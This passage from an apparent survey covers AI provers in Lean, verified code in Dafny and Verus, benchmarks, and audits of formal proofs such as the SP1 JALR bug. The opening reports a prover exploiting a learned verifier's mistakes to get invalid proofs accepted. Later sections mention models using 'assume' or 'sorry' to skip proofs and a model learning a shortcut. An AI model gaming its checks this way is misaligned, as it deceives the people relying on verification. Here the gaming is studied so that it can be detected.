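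The learned predictor makes mistakes, and the prover learned to exploit them. The share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8 per cent early in training to 28.9 per cent at step 250. Among weaker predictors, the true-or-false model by itself ended up accepting 74.1 per cent of invalid proofs, and a small, fast classifier accepted 99.6 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their sneaky provers, although here nobody had told the prover to deceive. The damage was limited because Lean still supplied many of the rewards. Users are not at risk if Lean checks every proof they receive.

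None of the three training runs raised the share of problems solved with 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning made the prover more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but didn't expand the range of problems it could solve. But the experiment was short, with a single pass through the training problems. After AlphaProof's much longer training, the final version solved about 30 per cent of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps. Hubert and colleagues report that early versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

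### From specialised provers to general models

The first provers to do well on competition problems were specialised. After OpenAI's 2022 prover, the next landmark was AlphaProof's result on the problems of the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest. It trained on variants of each problem it solved for two to three days. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which was in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold.

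DeepSeek-Prover-V2 followed in 2025, trained with reinforcement learning to divide theorems into subgoals. In Hubert and colleagues' comparison, it scored 88.9 per cent on the miniF2F test problems but only 5.3 per cent on their selection of Putnam problems. AlphaProof reached 27.9 per cent on the same Putnam problems using two TPU-minutes per problem. Later provers came close to solving all of miniF2F, and researchers moved on to harder collections.

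Systems also soon reported solving all of PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems on the benchmark's leaderboard had reported proofs of every problem by 30 September 2026. By then, many of the leading systems were general language models with access to Lean, often used within a human-designed workflow. In such a workflow, one copy of the model might plan the proof while others prove the separate lemmas.

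Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked in *h1* whether these workflows are necessary. Their program, h1, lets a general model edit a Lean file. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate tool checks it against the original statement. If the tool rejects the proof, a language model summarises what has worked and what has failed, and work continues from the same file until a proof passes or the money runs out. The model's weights never change, and it gets no instructions on how to organise the proof.

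With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about $8 each. It also solved 90 of the 100 algebra problems in FATE-X, which are at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond, at an average of $38 per problem. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, h1 solved 43 of them with a limit of $14.35 per problem. The published score for Leanstral 1.5, a specialised prover, was 34. On 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled, DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs with an estimated limit of 30 cents each, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 78.

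Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with several workflows that use the same underlying model:

| Problems and model | Designed workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 of 672 in four runs, $1.47 per problem | 598 in one run, $1.08 per problem |
| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 of 23, $118.35 per solved problem | 9 of 23, $43.92 per solved problem |
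| Five open problems of Erdős, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 per success | 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success |

The workflows still did slightly better than h1 in some cases. MerLean proved one more theorem than h1 with the same model, and AlphaProof Nexus solved a sixth Erdős problem that h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts. Using a newer model made more difference than either design. h1 solved 13 of the FormalQualBench theorems with Claude Opus 4.8 and 14 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

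The way a model communicates with Lean still matters a lot. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase makes the model write out the whole proof again after each round of feedback, so it spends most of the money on repeated text. Persistence also matters, and h1's longest successful attempts took up to 95 hours and produced up to 7,124 lines of proof.

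These figures come from h1's own developers, and the dollar amounts don't include the cost of training the models. A user no longer needs a specialised prover to get strong results, but the results don't show that training on Lean has become unnecessary. Most of the general models are black boxes, and their makers may have trained them on many Lean proofs. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small provers with a good search method can compete with large general models when both use the same amount of computing. Their own prover solved 50.8 per cent of miniF2F's test problems in 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing.

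Better provers also help find unfaithful formalisations. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements listed as open in the Formal Conjectures collection, and it settled eight. It also disproved several statements in a few lines because they were formalised wrongly. The collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, lacked a hypothesis. An automatic prover can now test a whole collection for statements that are too strong, though it is less help with ones that are too weak.

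### Short proofs and instructive ones

A pass-or-fail reward takes no account of how a proof reads. This theorem says that a number added to itself is twice the number:

```lean
theorem n_plus_n (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ n := Nat.zero_le n
  have h₂ : n ≤ n + n := Nat.le_add_left n n
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` is an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, and it proves the theorem on its own. The two `have` lines establish true facts that the proof doesn't need. A model would earn a reward of 1 with or without them, so the reward doesn't train it to leave them out.

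Some training methods favour shorter proofs. AlphaProof deducts one point per tactic, so the version above earns −3 and `omega` by itself earns −1. Time limits can have a similar effect. Kim and Yun found that a limit of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, and they suspect that the shorter limit steered the model towards concise proofs. But the number of tactics is a poor measure of how well a proof explains a theorem. The shortest proof here, `omega`, gives a reader no idea why the theorem is true.

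Other programs shorten finished proofs. Kripner and Straka's prover tries removing each tactic and checks whether the proof still works. In one training run, this simplified 59 per cent of the proofs with more than one tactic. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) deletes unused facts and tries a fixed list of 15 shorter tactics wherever a tactic finishes a goal, and Lean checks every edit. One pass removed 19.7 per cent of the tokens from a model's proofs of miniF2F problems, and repeated passes removed 27.5 per cent. On a sample of human-written files from Mathlib, one pass removed only 0.27 per cent. The two sets contain different mathematics, but the gap suggests that the model's proofs contained much more unnecessary material.

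Models can also learn to shorten proofs, though estimates of the benefit vary widely. ProofOptimizer, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned from its own verified rewrites and through reinforcement learning. Bourigault cites reported reductions of 87.9 per cent on miniF2F proofs and 57.2 per cent on PutnamBench proofs. These figures aren't comparable with Bourigault's own results, because the two projects used different samples and averaging methods.

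Training played a smaller role in Bourigault's own experiments. She trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 7,708 pairs of original and shortened proofs and had it rewrite whole proofs. Training raised the average reduction in length on 19 PutnamBench proofs from 2.8 to 5.5 per cent, while her program without a language model achieved 16.1 per cent after repeated passes. When she used models for small local edits, a model not trained for the task but given four examples in its prompt did slightly better than the trained one. Much of the apparent benefit of training came from trying many edits and keeping those that Lean accepted.

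She also found that a model can learn a shortcut instead of mathematical skill from its training data, even when Lean has guaranteed that every edit in the data is valid. Her program tried replacement tactics in a fixed order and stopped at the first that worked, so the successful tactic was always the last one tried. A model trained to pick the successful tactic was right every time, but so was a rule that chose the last tactic without looking at the goal. After she changed the program to try the whole list, a newly trained model picked the best replacement for 70.1 per cent of the test goals, compared with 36.9 per cent for the best untrained model.

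Shortening can also make a proof less instructive. Bourigault's program has a rule against replacing a step that names a particular theorem with a general automatic tactic, because she considers the specific version easier to maintain. The trained model often broke this rule. On one set of competition proofs, it did so in 526 of the 753 edits that used tactics from the program's list, commonly by replacing an explicit argument with automation. Bourigault doesn't claim that the shortened proofs are easier to read, and she didn't test them on readers. Lean can't supply a reward for good explanations, so a developer who wanted one would need people or another model to judge the proofs, and a prover could learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

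## Having models write programs with proofs of correctness

Models can also write software together with a proof that it meets its specification, a task researchers call vericoding. A proof about a program has to account for things that most mathematical theorems don't involve, such as variables that change value as the program runs and loops that may repeat any number of times or never stop.

### Binary search in Dafny

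Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny method below performs a binary search. It looks for a number in a sorted list by comparing the number with the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating.

```dafny
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  requires forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < a.Length ==> a[j] <= a[k]
  ensures 0 <= i ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == key
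  ensures i < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] != key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < lo ==> a[j] < key
    invariant forall j :: hi <= j < a.Length ==> key < a[j]
    decreases hi - lo
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key      { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if key < a[mid] { hi := mid; }
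    else                 { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The array `a` is a list with positions numbered from 0. The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller has to guarantee: the array is in ascending order. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which the method guarantees: if the result is zero or more, the key is at that position, and if the result is negative, the key is not in the array.

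The search still has to cover the positions from `lo` up to, but not including, `hi`. In [2, 5, 7, 11, 13], a search for 11 first checks the 7 at position 2 and moves `lo` to 3. It then checks the 13 at position 4, moves `hi` to 4, and finds 11 at position 3.

The proof relies on loop invariants, which are statements that are true before the loop starts and remain true after each pass. Here, the invariants are that every entry before `lo` is smaller than the key and every entry from `hi` onwards is larger. If the loop ends without finding the key, `lo` equals `hi`, so these two groups make up the whole array and the key isn't in it.

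Dafny uses the `decreases` line to prove that the loop terminates. The difference `hi - lo` is a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't go below zero, so the loop must stop. Dafny would reject a version with `lo := mid` instead of `lo := mid + 1`, because with one entry left to search and a key larger than that entry, `lo` would never change and the loop would run forever.

To check the method, Dafny turns the code and its annotations into logical formulas called verification conditions. They include the following:

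- the invariants hold at the start;
- `mid` is always a valid position in the array;
- each branch of the loop preserves the invariants;
- each pass reduces `hi - lo`;
- the postcondition holds wherever the method returns.

Dafny passes these conditions to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a set of formulas true. For example, in the branch where `a[mid] < key`, Dafny has to show that every entry up to and including position `mid` is smaller than the key. It gives Z3 the known facts along with the negation of this conclusion, that some position `j` up to `mid` has an entry at least as large as the key. But the array is sorted, so `a[j]` is at most `a[mid]`, which is smaller than the key. No values make all the formulas true, so the condition holds, and the author did not have to write a proof of it.

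The solver can also fail to verify a correct program. If the author deletes the last invariant, the method works as before, but Dafny reports that the second `ensures` line might not hold. After a loop, the verifier can use only what the invariants state about the variables the loop changed. Much of the work in Dafny is therefore finding invariants and adding intermediate facts that help the solver.

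### Solvers and explicit proofs

Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, so `(lo + hi) / 2` is always the midpoint. Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size. A 32-bit signed integer, for example, can't hold a sum above 2,147,483,647, so a proof in Verus has to show that no such overflow can happen.

In Lean, the author has to supply a proof of every condition. The theorem below covers the branch described above and, for simplicity, treats the array as a function from positions to whole numbers:

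```lean
theorem left_part (a : Nat → Int) (key : Int) (mid : Nat)
    (sorted : ∀ j k, j ≤ k → a j ≤ a k) (h : a mid < key) :
    ∀ j, j < mid + 1 → a j < key := by
  intro j hj
  have hle : a j ≤ a mid := sorted j mid (by omega)
  exact Int.lt_of_le_of_lt hle h
```

The proof takes any position j up to `mid`, uses the ordering to show that `a j` is at most `a mid`, and combines this with `a mid < key`. Lean's automatic tactics could shorten it, but the kernel would still check the result.

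Dafny users have to trust both the program that generates the verification conditions and Z3. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026), which compares the languages, describes Z3 as a massive system with a known history of bugs. Lean's kernel is far smaller, although it has had soundness bugs too.

Dafny also has ways to skip a proof. An author can write `assume false`, after which the verifier accepts anything. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in model-written verified code, cites the documentation for three other features: one that marks a statement as an unproved axiom, one that turns off verification for a declaration, and one that connects to code outside Dafny. A checker for model-written programs has to look for all of these, as a Lean checker looks for `sorry`.

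### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the main early measurement. It contains 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. The tasks came from existing verification benchmarks, ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of the tasks from one language to another.

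In each task, the model received a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. It filled both gaps at once, and could change the program to make the proof easier. A script looked for known ways to cheat, and then Dafny, Verus or Lean checked the result. If either check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. It had five attempts, or ten on a set of problems about arithmetic with very large numbers.

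| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The Lean figures leave out 4,006 tasks that had weaker specifications and often allowed trivial solutions. In a test on one set of tasks, adding a description in ordinary language didn't significantly help.

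Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original task.

### AlgoVeri and the difference between languages

The benchmark's three scores aren't directly comparable, because the languages had different tasks, and even versions of the same task could differ in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to fix this. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, balanced trees and shortest paths.

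The binary search specification, like the sorting one, doesn't limit running time, so a program that checks every entry in turn would meet it. In AlgoVeri, a language model therefore judges whether each program the verifier accepts uses the requested algorithm. The first figure in each cell below is the share of programs that the verifier accepted, and the second is the share that also passed the model's check.

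| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten attempts of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

The judge rejected some programs that used `assume` or `sorry` to get around the proof, and others that verified a simpler algorithm than the requested one. Dafny was the easiest language for all three models, but whether Verus or Lean was harder depended on the model. Using identical specifications put Lean at some disadvantage, because the specifications aren't always written in the style that suits Lean best.

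The model's errors help explain the scores. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash corrected its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic, such as repairing invariants. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds. Verus code must follow both Rust's strict rules and Verus's own, and models have seen little of it in training. In Lean, the model often cited theorems that don't exist, and when it found real ones, it often failed to apply them correctly.

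Training data probably affects Lean's scores as well. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They also tested a newer Lean feature that generates verification conditions much as Dafny does, and at least one model solved only 7.6 per cent of the tasks that used it. They attribute the low score to the feature's novelty.

### How models repair a failed proof

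Most systems put the model in a loop with the verifier. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), AutoVerus, a system for Rust, first drafts a proof, then refines it with general tips, and finally debugs it with the verifier's error messages.

Some models use these messages much better than others. Over 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. When Zhao and colleagues held the number of generated programs constant, repair gave GPT-OSS-120B no clear advantage over fresh attempts, and long repair chains often did worse.

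Better tools and more attempts can help models solve many more specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 Lean specifications from the vericoding benchmark. When he used the original method without extended reasoning, the leading American models did about as well as their predecessors. When he let GPT-5.4 search Mathlib and call Lean as it worked, with up to 50 model calls per specification, it solved 95.0 per cent.

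The 27 per cent from 2025 covers a larger set of tasks, so the two scores don't measure progress exactly, but they show that the old figure is no longer a useful estimate of what models can do in Lean. Yao also tried running several agents and choosing which ones to continue. This solved more medium-difficulty problems at a lower cost, but a single uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest problems.

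Results on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks, have changed just as sharply. OpenAI's o3 had a proof success rate of 4.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 announcement by the company Harmonic that its prover Aristotle reached 96.8 per cent on proof generation. Harmonic also reported errors in 10 per cent of VERINA's specifications, although the benchmark's makers had tested them.

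### From Rust code to Lean proofs

Companies rarely write their software in Lean, so verifying it in Lean requires translating it first. Aeneas, a tool from Microsoft and the French research institute Inria, translates Rust programs into Lean functions. In Rust, two references that can be used to change data never point to the same data. Microsoft notes, in explaining why it chose Rust, that proofs about C code often have to establish this separately.

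Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the approach applied to SymCrypt, the production library that provides cryptography for Windows and Azure. In July 2026 Microsoft published complete proofs for its Rust versions of SHA-3 (a family of hash functions) and ML-KEM (an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers). Test builds of Windows already used this code.

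The team first translates the official standard into Lean, keeping the loops and variable names close to the original so that a cryptographer can compare the two line by line. Lean can run this specification, so the team also tests it against the standard's published examples. The theorems state that each Rust function returns the result the specification requires. One function transforms a list of 256 numbers in place. Aeneas turns it into a Lean function that takes the old list and returns a new one, or an error if the Rust program would crash.

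AI agents write a large part of the proofs and repair them when the code changes. They don't edit the Rust code, so they can't simplify the program to make it easier to verify. They also help draft the specifications, which people then audit. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, says the team is verifying code faster than they can write it, according to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean. Microsoft's own account includes no figures for hours or costs.

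*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* by Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describes in more detail which proofs the AI completed. The project verified parts of zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs. A zkVM runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the run was correct, so others can check the result without rerunning the program.

One of the verified functions decides how far to shrink a data set in the next round of a protocol by returning the smallest of up to three limits. Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved that the result never exceeds the first limit. It began with a helper lemma: if a program returns a when a < b and b otherwise, the result is at most b. It then worked through the function's branches and applied the lemma at the end. Aleph proved the bound for a second limit in a similar way, although that theorem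 covers only the case where the third limit doesn't apply. Four other theorems about the function still contained `sorry` when Klaus and colleagues wrote their report.

Aleph and Aristotle were reliable on branching, simple arithmetic and routine unfolding of definitions. People still had to find loop invariants, prove equations that needed a careful choice of Mathlib theorems, and decide what to assume about outside code. The sample is small, and the GPT-5.4 results suggest that this division of labour may change quickly.

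Translation has limits too. Aeneas couldn't translate one general-purpose function, so the team rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler Rust program and verified the rewrite. Klaus and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewrite.

### A chain from specification to chip

Hardware designers face a similar problem, because the design that goes to the factory is several translations away from the original specification. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a group of AI agents through this whole process in five weeks. The agents produced a compiler, a small operating layer and a processor design, which he submitted for manufacture on a shared chip.

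Lean's kernel checks the first step, from the specification to the circuit descriptions that a Lean program generates. Ordinary chip-design software then turns these into Verilog, a hardware description language, and then into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. No general tool could import Verilog into Lean, so Hickey used an equivalence checker to compare the designs. It uses a solver to search for inputs that make the two circuits produce different outputs. If there are none, the circuits are equivalent, but users have to trust the solver and the checking software.

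In the version of 10 August, only 288 of the processor's 902 flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits, came from kernel-checked descriptions. Agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and reports on his own project, so his speed is weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer could do.

### The SP1 Hypercube case

SP1 Hypercube is a zkVM from the company Succinct. It runs programs written in RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions. For each instruction, SP1 fills in a row of numbers that must satisfy equations. If the equations are wrong, SP1 could certify an incorrect calculation or fail to certify a correct one.

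In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that the company and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the "entire core" of the system, covering 62 instructions, against the official formal specification of RISC-V. Each theorem has roughly this form: if a row satisfies SP1's equations and matches the machine's current state, SP1 updates the machine exactly as the RISC-V specification requires. The listed assumptions include the correctness of the tool that extracted the equations from Rust and of the mechanism that connects different parts of the system.

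In May 2026, Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* reported a bug in JALR, one of the 62 instructions. JALR makes a program jump to another address, which RISC-V computes by adding two numbers and setting the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the second step and then required the sum to be divisible by four.

If the two numbers add up to 1001, for example, a correct processor jumps to address 1000. SP1 instead tests whether 1001 is divisible by four, and its prover crashes. An attacker might use a program with such a jump to stop the system from producing proofs. Compilers almost never generate these jumps, but RISC-V allows them. A standard suite of 64 tests exposed the bug and showed that SP1 had never implemented one instruction.

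The theorem about JALR had an extra hypothesis that the sum is divisible by four, which excluded every input that triggers the bug. According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make the hypothesis provable from the equations.

Proving the theorem would not have exposed the bug either. SP1's equations already reject any sum that isn't divisible by four, and setting the last digit to zero doesn't change the sums they accept. The theorem concerns soundness, but the bug makes SP1 reject a correct step, which is a failure of completeness. Ruling it out would have required proving that SP1 can certify every valid step, which the project did not attempt. Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0.

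After this discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem in the project with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification. The audit found more problems, this time in the proofs themselves. A copying error had given the theorem for the comparison instruction SLTI two hypotheses that required the same number to be both 0 and 1. The theorem therefore applied to no possible case, although SP1's implementation turned out to be correct. Other theorems checked instructions that load two or four bytes from memory against the specification for loading one byte.

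| Instructions | Claimed | Complete, correct proofs | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI had contradictory hypotheses |
| Jumps, branches and related | 10 | 7 | JALR excluded valid inputs, and two had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs contained gaps, four of them with the wrong specification, and one instruction had no theorem |

This leaves 51 of the 62 instructions with complete and correct proofs. Automatic checks could have found the gaps and missing theorems before the announcement. Finding the contradictory hypotheses and wrong specifications required a person or a model to read the statements.

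The 51 theorems also concern single instructions, so they don't prove that SP1 correctly joins the steps of a long program. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) went further for another zkVM in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*. They prove that if the system's equations hold, a complete run of the program exists, apart from a negligible chance of error in a randomised check. They still had to trust some of the code that gathers the equations from different components. Gunton recommends that projects state a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, and record exactly which version of the software the proofs cover.

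### What program proofs usually omit

A proof covers only the behaviour its formal model includes. SymCrypt's theorems are about the results functions return, so they would still be true if a function took longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker who can measure such differences may be able to work out the key. Timing that leaks information in this way is called a side channel, and power use can be another. SymCrypt's engineers write code to avoid timing differences, but ruling them out would take a separate proof that also accounts for the compiler and the processor.

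Correct code can also implement an insecure algorithm, so proofs of security need their own definitions of what an attacker can do. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) describes Lean security proofs for 172 cryptographic constructions, 110 of which have a full chain from Rust code to the security theorem.

Proofs about programs also depend on assumptions about settings, hardware and tools. The SP1 proofs assume that an optional memory-protection feature is off. SymCrypt uses special processor instructions for speed, and its proofs rely on small hand-written models of some of them. If a model doesn't match the real processor, the theorem may not hold for the program that users run. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to protect personal data in statistics, has its own tool to convert Lean code into the deployed program. According to Lean FRO, that tool is part of SampCert's trusted base.

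Engineers need to know about these gaps to judge them. For each verified SymCrypt function, Microsoft generates a web page that lists the function's preconditions, its guarantees and any models or assumptions the proof relies on. A programmer who knows the function but not Lean can then notice when a precondition excludes inputs the function will receive, as the JALR hypothesis did.

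## What formal proof costs compared with checking by weaker models

A developer who wants checkable answers can have a weaker model judge them, or can require proofs that Lean accepts. Lean proofs can cost more in five ways:

- Questions no longer answered: the model may solve a problem in ordinary language but fail to prove the result in Lean.
- Computation: writing a formal proof and checking it both take processor time.
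- Length: formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, and someone may have to recheck and repair them.
- Delay: an answer may be ready hours or weeks before its proof.
- Human work on statements: someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question.

Checking by weaker models also has a drawback, the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its answers easy to check. Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of this loss in their experiment by using a separate translator model.

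### Questions without a formal answer

Formal provers used to lag on competition problems. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, without tools, in two sessions of four and a half hours. The formal route was clearly slower, although the systems faced different problems a year apart, so these results don't isolate the effect of using Lean. But the OpenAI model's proofs needed human graders, in this case three former IMO medallists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

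That gap has since closed. Both kinds of system attempted the same twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver, which works in Lean, scored 120 out of 120, according to a case study by ZenML. The best model working in ordinary language scored 103, and the best human contestant scored 110. These figures appear to come from Axiom, and they compare different systems rather than one model working both ways.

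AxiomProver also needed extra time for its formal proofs. According to the timeline on Lean's website, it solved eight of the twelve problems during the competition. It solved the other four afterward. At ten points each, the first eight would have earned 80 points, well below 103.

By 2026, systems working in Lean, such as Moalla and colleagues' h1, could solve complete sets of competition problems, so performance on these problems no longer distinguished formal proof from checking by weaker models.

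Research problems are harder to formalise because their definitions are often missing from Mathlib. Only about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 had Lean proofs. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" but gives no percentage. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results came out without full verification. That is somewhat lower than the roughly 58 per cent without Lean proofs, and the representative may have counted other kinds of checking.

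OpenAI says it will add formalisations as it obtains them, so the 42 per cent shows how far the formal proofs lagged behind the manuscripts on one date, not that the model tried to formalise the other results and failed. Most of the model's failures came before formalisation. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even if each manuscript settled a separate problem, more than four-fifths of the problems led to no published result in either form.

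### Computation and delay

The best-documented large formalisation is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, with a companion paper by Wiles and Richard Taylor. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of agents running its language model Claude had written a complete proof in Lean. The work took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines, so the agents used an average of about 200,000 tokens per theorem, or 460 per line.

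Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the simpler statements below it were true, while other agents worked on those. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before trying to prove it, and found several that were false.

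Because the platform compiled each proof separately, the team then had to check that the proofs all fitted together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that building the whole project from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours. This is far more than the 34 minutes the official kernel needs for Mathlib, but unlike a kernel check, a build also reruns all the tactics. A small model judging a few pages of ordinary mathematics uses negligible computing by comparison.

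Individuals can take on smaller projects. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

Comparing token counts across projects can be misleading. Meta's ATLAS project translated 26 textbooks into more than 630,000 lines of Lean using over 183 billion tokens, according to Machine Heart's *How Meta's AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens to Build a Massive Lean Math Library*. That is about 290,000 tokens per line, over 600 times the Fermat figure. But Anthropic counted only output tokens, and a total that includes input grows every time a model rereads a file. The two projects may therefore be much closer in cost than the counts suggest.

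For a new result, it is more useful to compare the effort of formalising a proof with the effort of finding it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Formalising and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?*. This is one case, reported by the company itself, and elapsed time doesn't show how much computing each stage used.

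A delay of 17 hours or 11 days is long compared with a small model, which can judge a solution in seconds, but short compared with the human review of Wiles's proof. Wiles presented the proof in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap about two months later, and the corrected version appeared in May 1995. Researchers can also choose to wait for Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result on fluid equations because its Lean verification had not finished.

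Until recently, formalisation was slow even when the mathematics was simple. In Spektrum's 2025 article *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Bonn mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks when all the definitions are already available. At one week per page, a person would need about 147 years to formalise the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,654 pages. Axiom announced in November 2026 that its agents had formalised it.

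### Length and the de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof of the same result. Axiom's version of the Stacks Project has about 16 million lines, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The company's paper on the extended Riemann hypothesis has 73 pages, Inc. Russia reports. Anthropic counts about 10.5 million lines for Fermat, excluding generated boilerplate. The sources give the lengths of ordinary proofs in pages, so the factors below assume 40 lines to a page.

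| Ordinary text | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines of Lean per page | Estimated de Bruijn factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks Project | 7,654 | 16 million | 2,100 | 50 |
| Axiom's paper on the extended Riemann hypothesis | 73 | 1.33 million | 18,200 | 460 |
| Fermat: the two papers of 1995 | 129 | 10.5 million | 81,400 | 2,000 |
| Fermat: the same papers and four earlier ones | 366 | 10.5 million | 28,700 | 720 |

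The two rows for Fermat show how much the factor depends on what counts as the ordinary proof. The 1995 papers rely on earlier theorems that were not in Mathlib, so Claude had to prove the cases it needed. The last row adds the papers by Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and Jerrold Tunnell that Anthropic cites for those theorems. A book by Robert Langlands is another source, and including it would lower the factor further.

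The Stacks Project gives the fairest estimate because it builds its subject from college-level algebra and so contains much of its own background. A factor of 50 is still high, and the factor also depends on the subject. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post reports factors of around 1,000 for theorems about multi-tape Turing machines in the proof assistant Isabelle. In an ordinary proof, one might just write that the machine copies a string, while a formal proof has to specify how the machine moves and prove that each tape ends up in the right state. Another commenter points to a complexity theory library in Lean and attributes its size more to AI authorship than to the subject.

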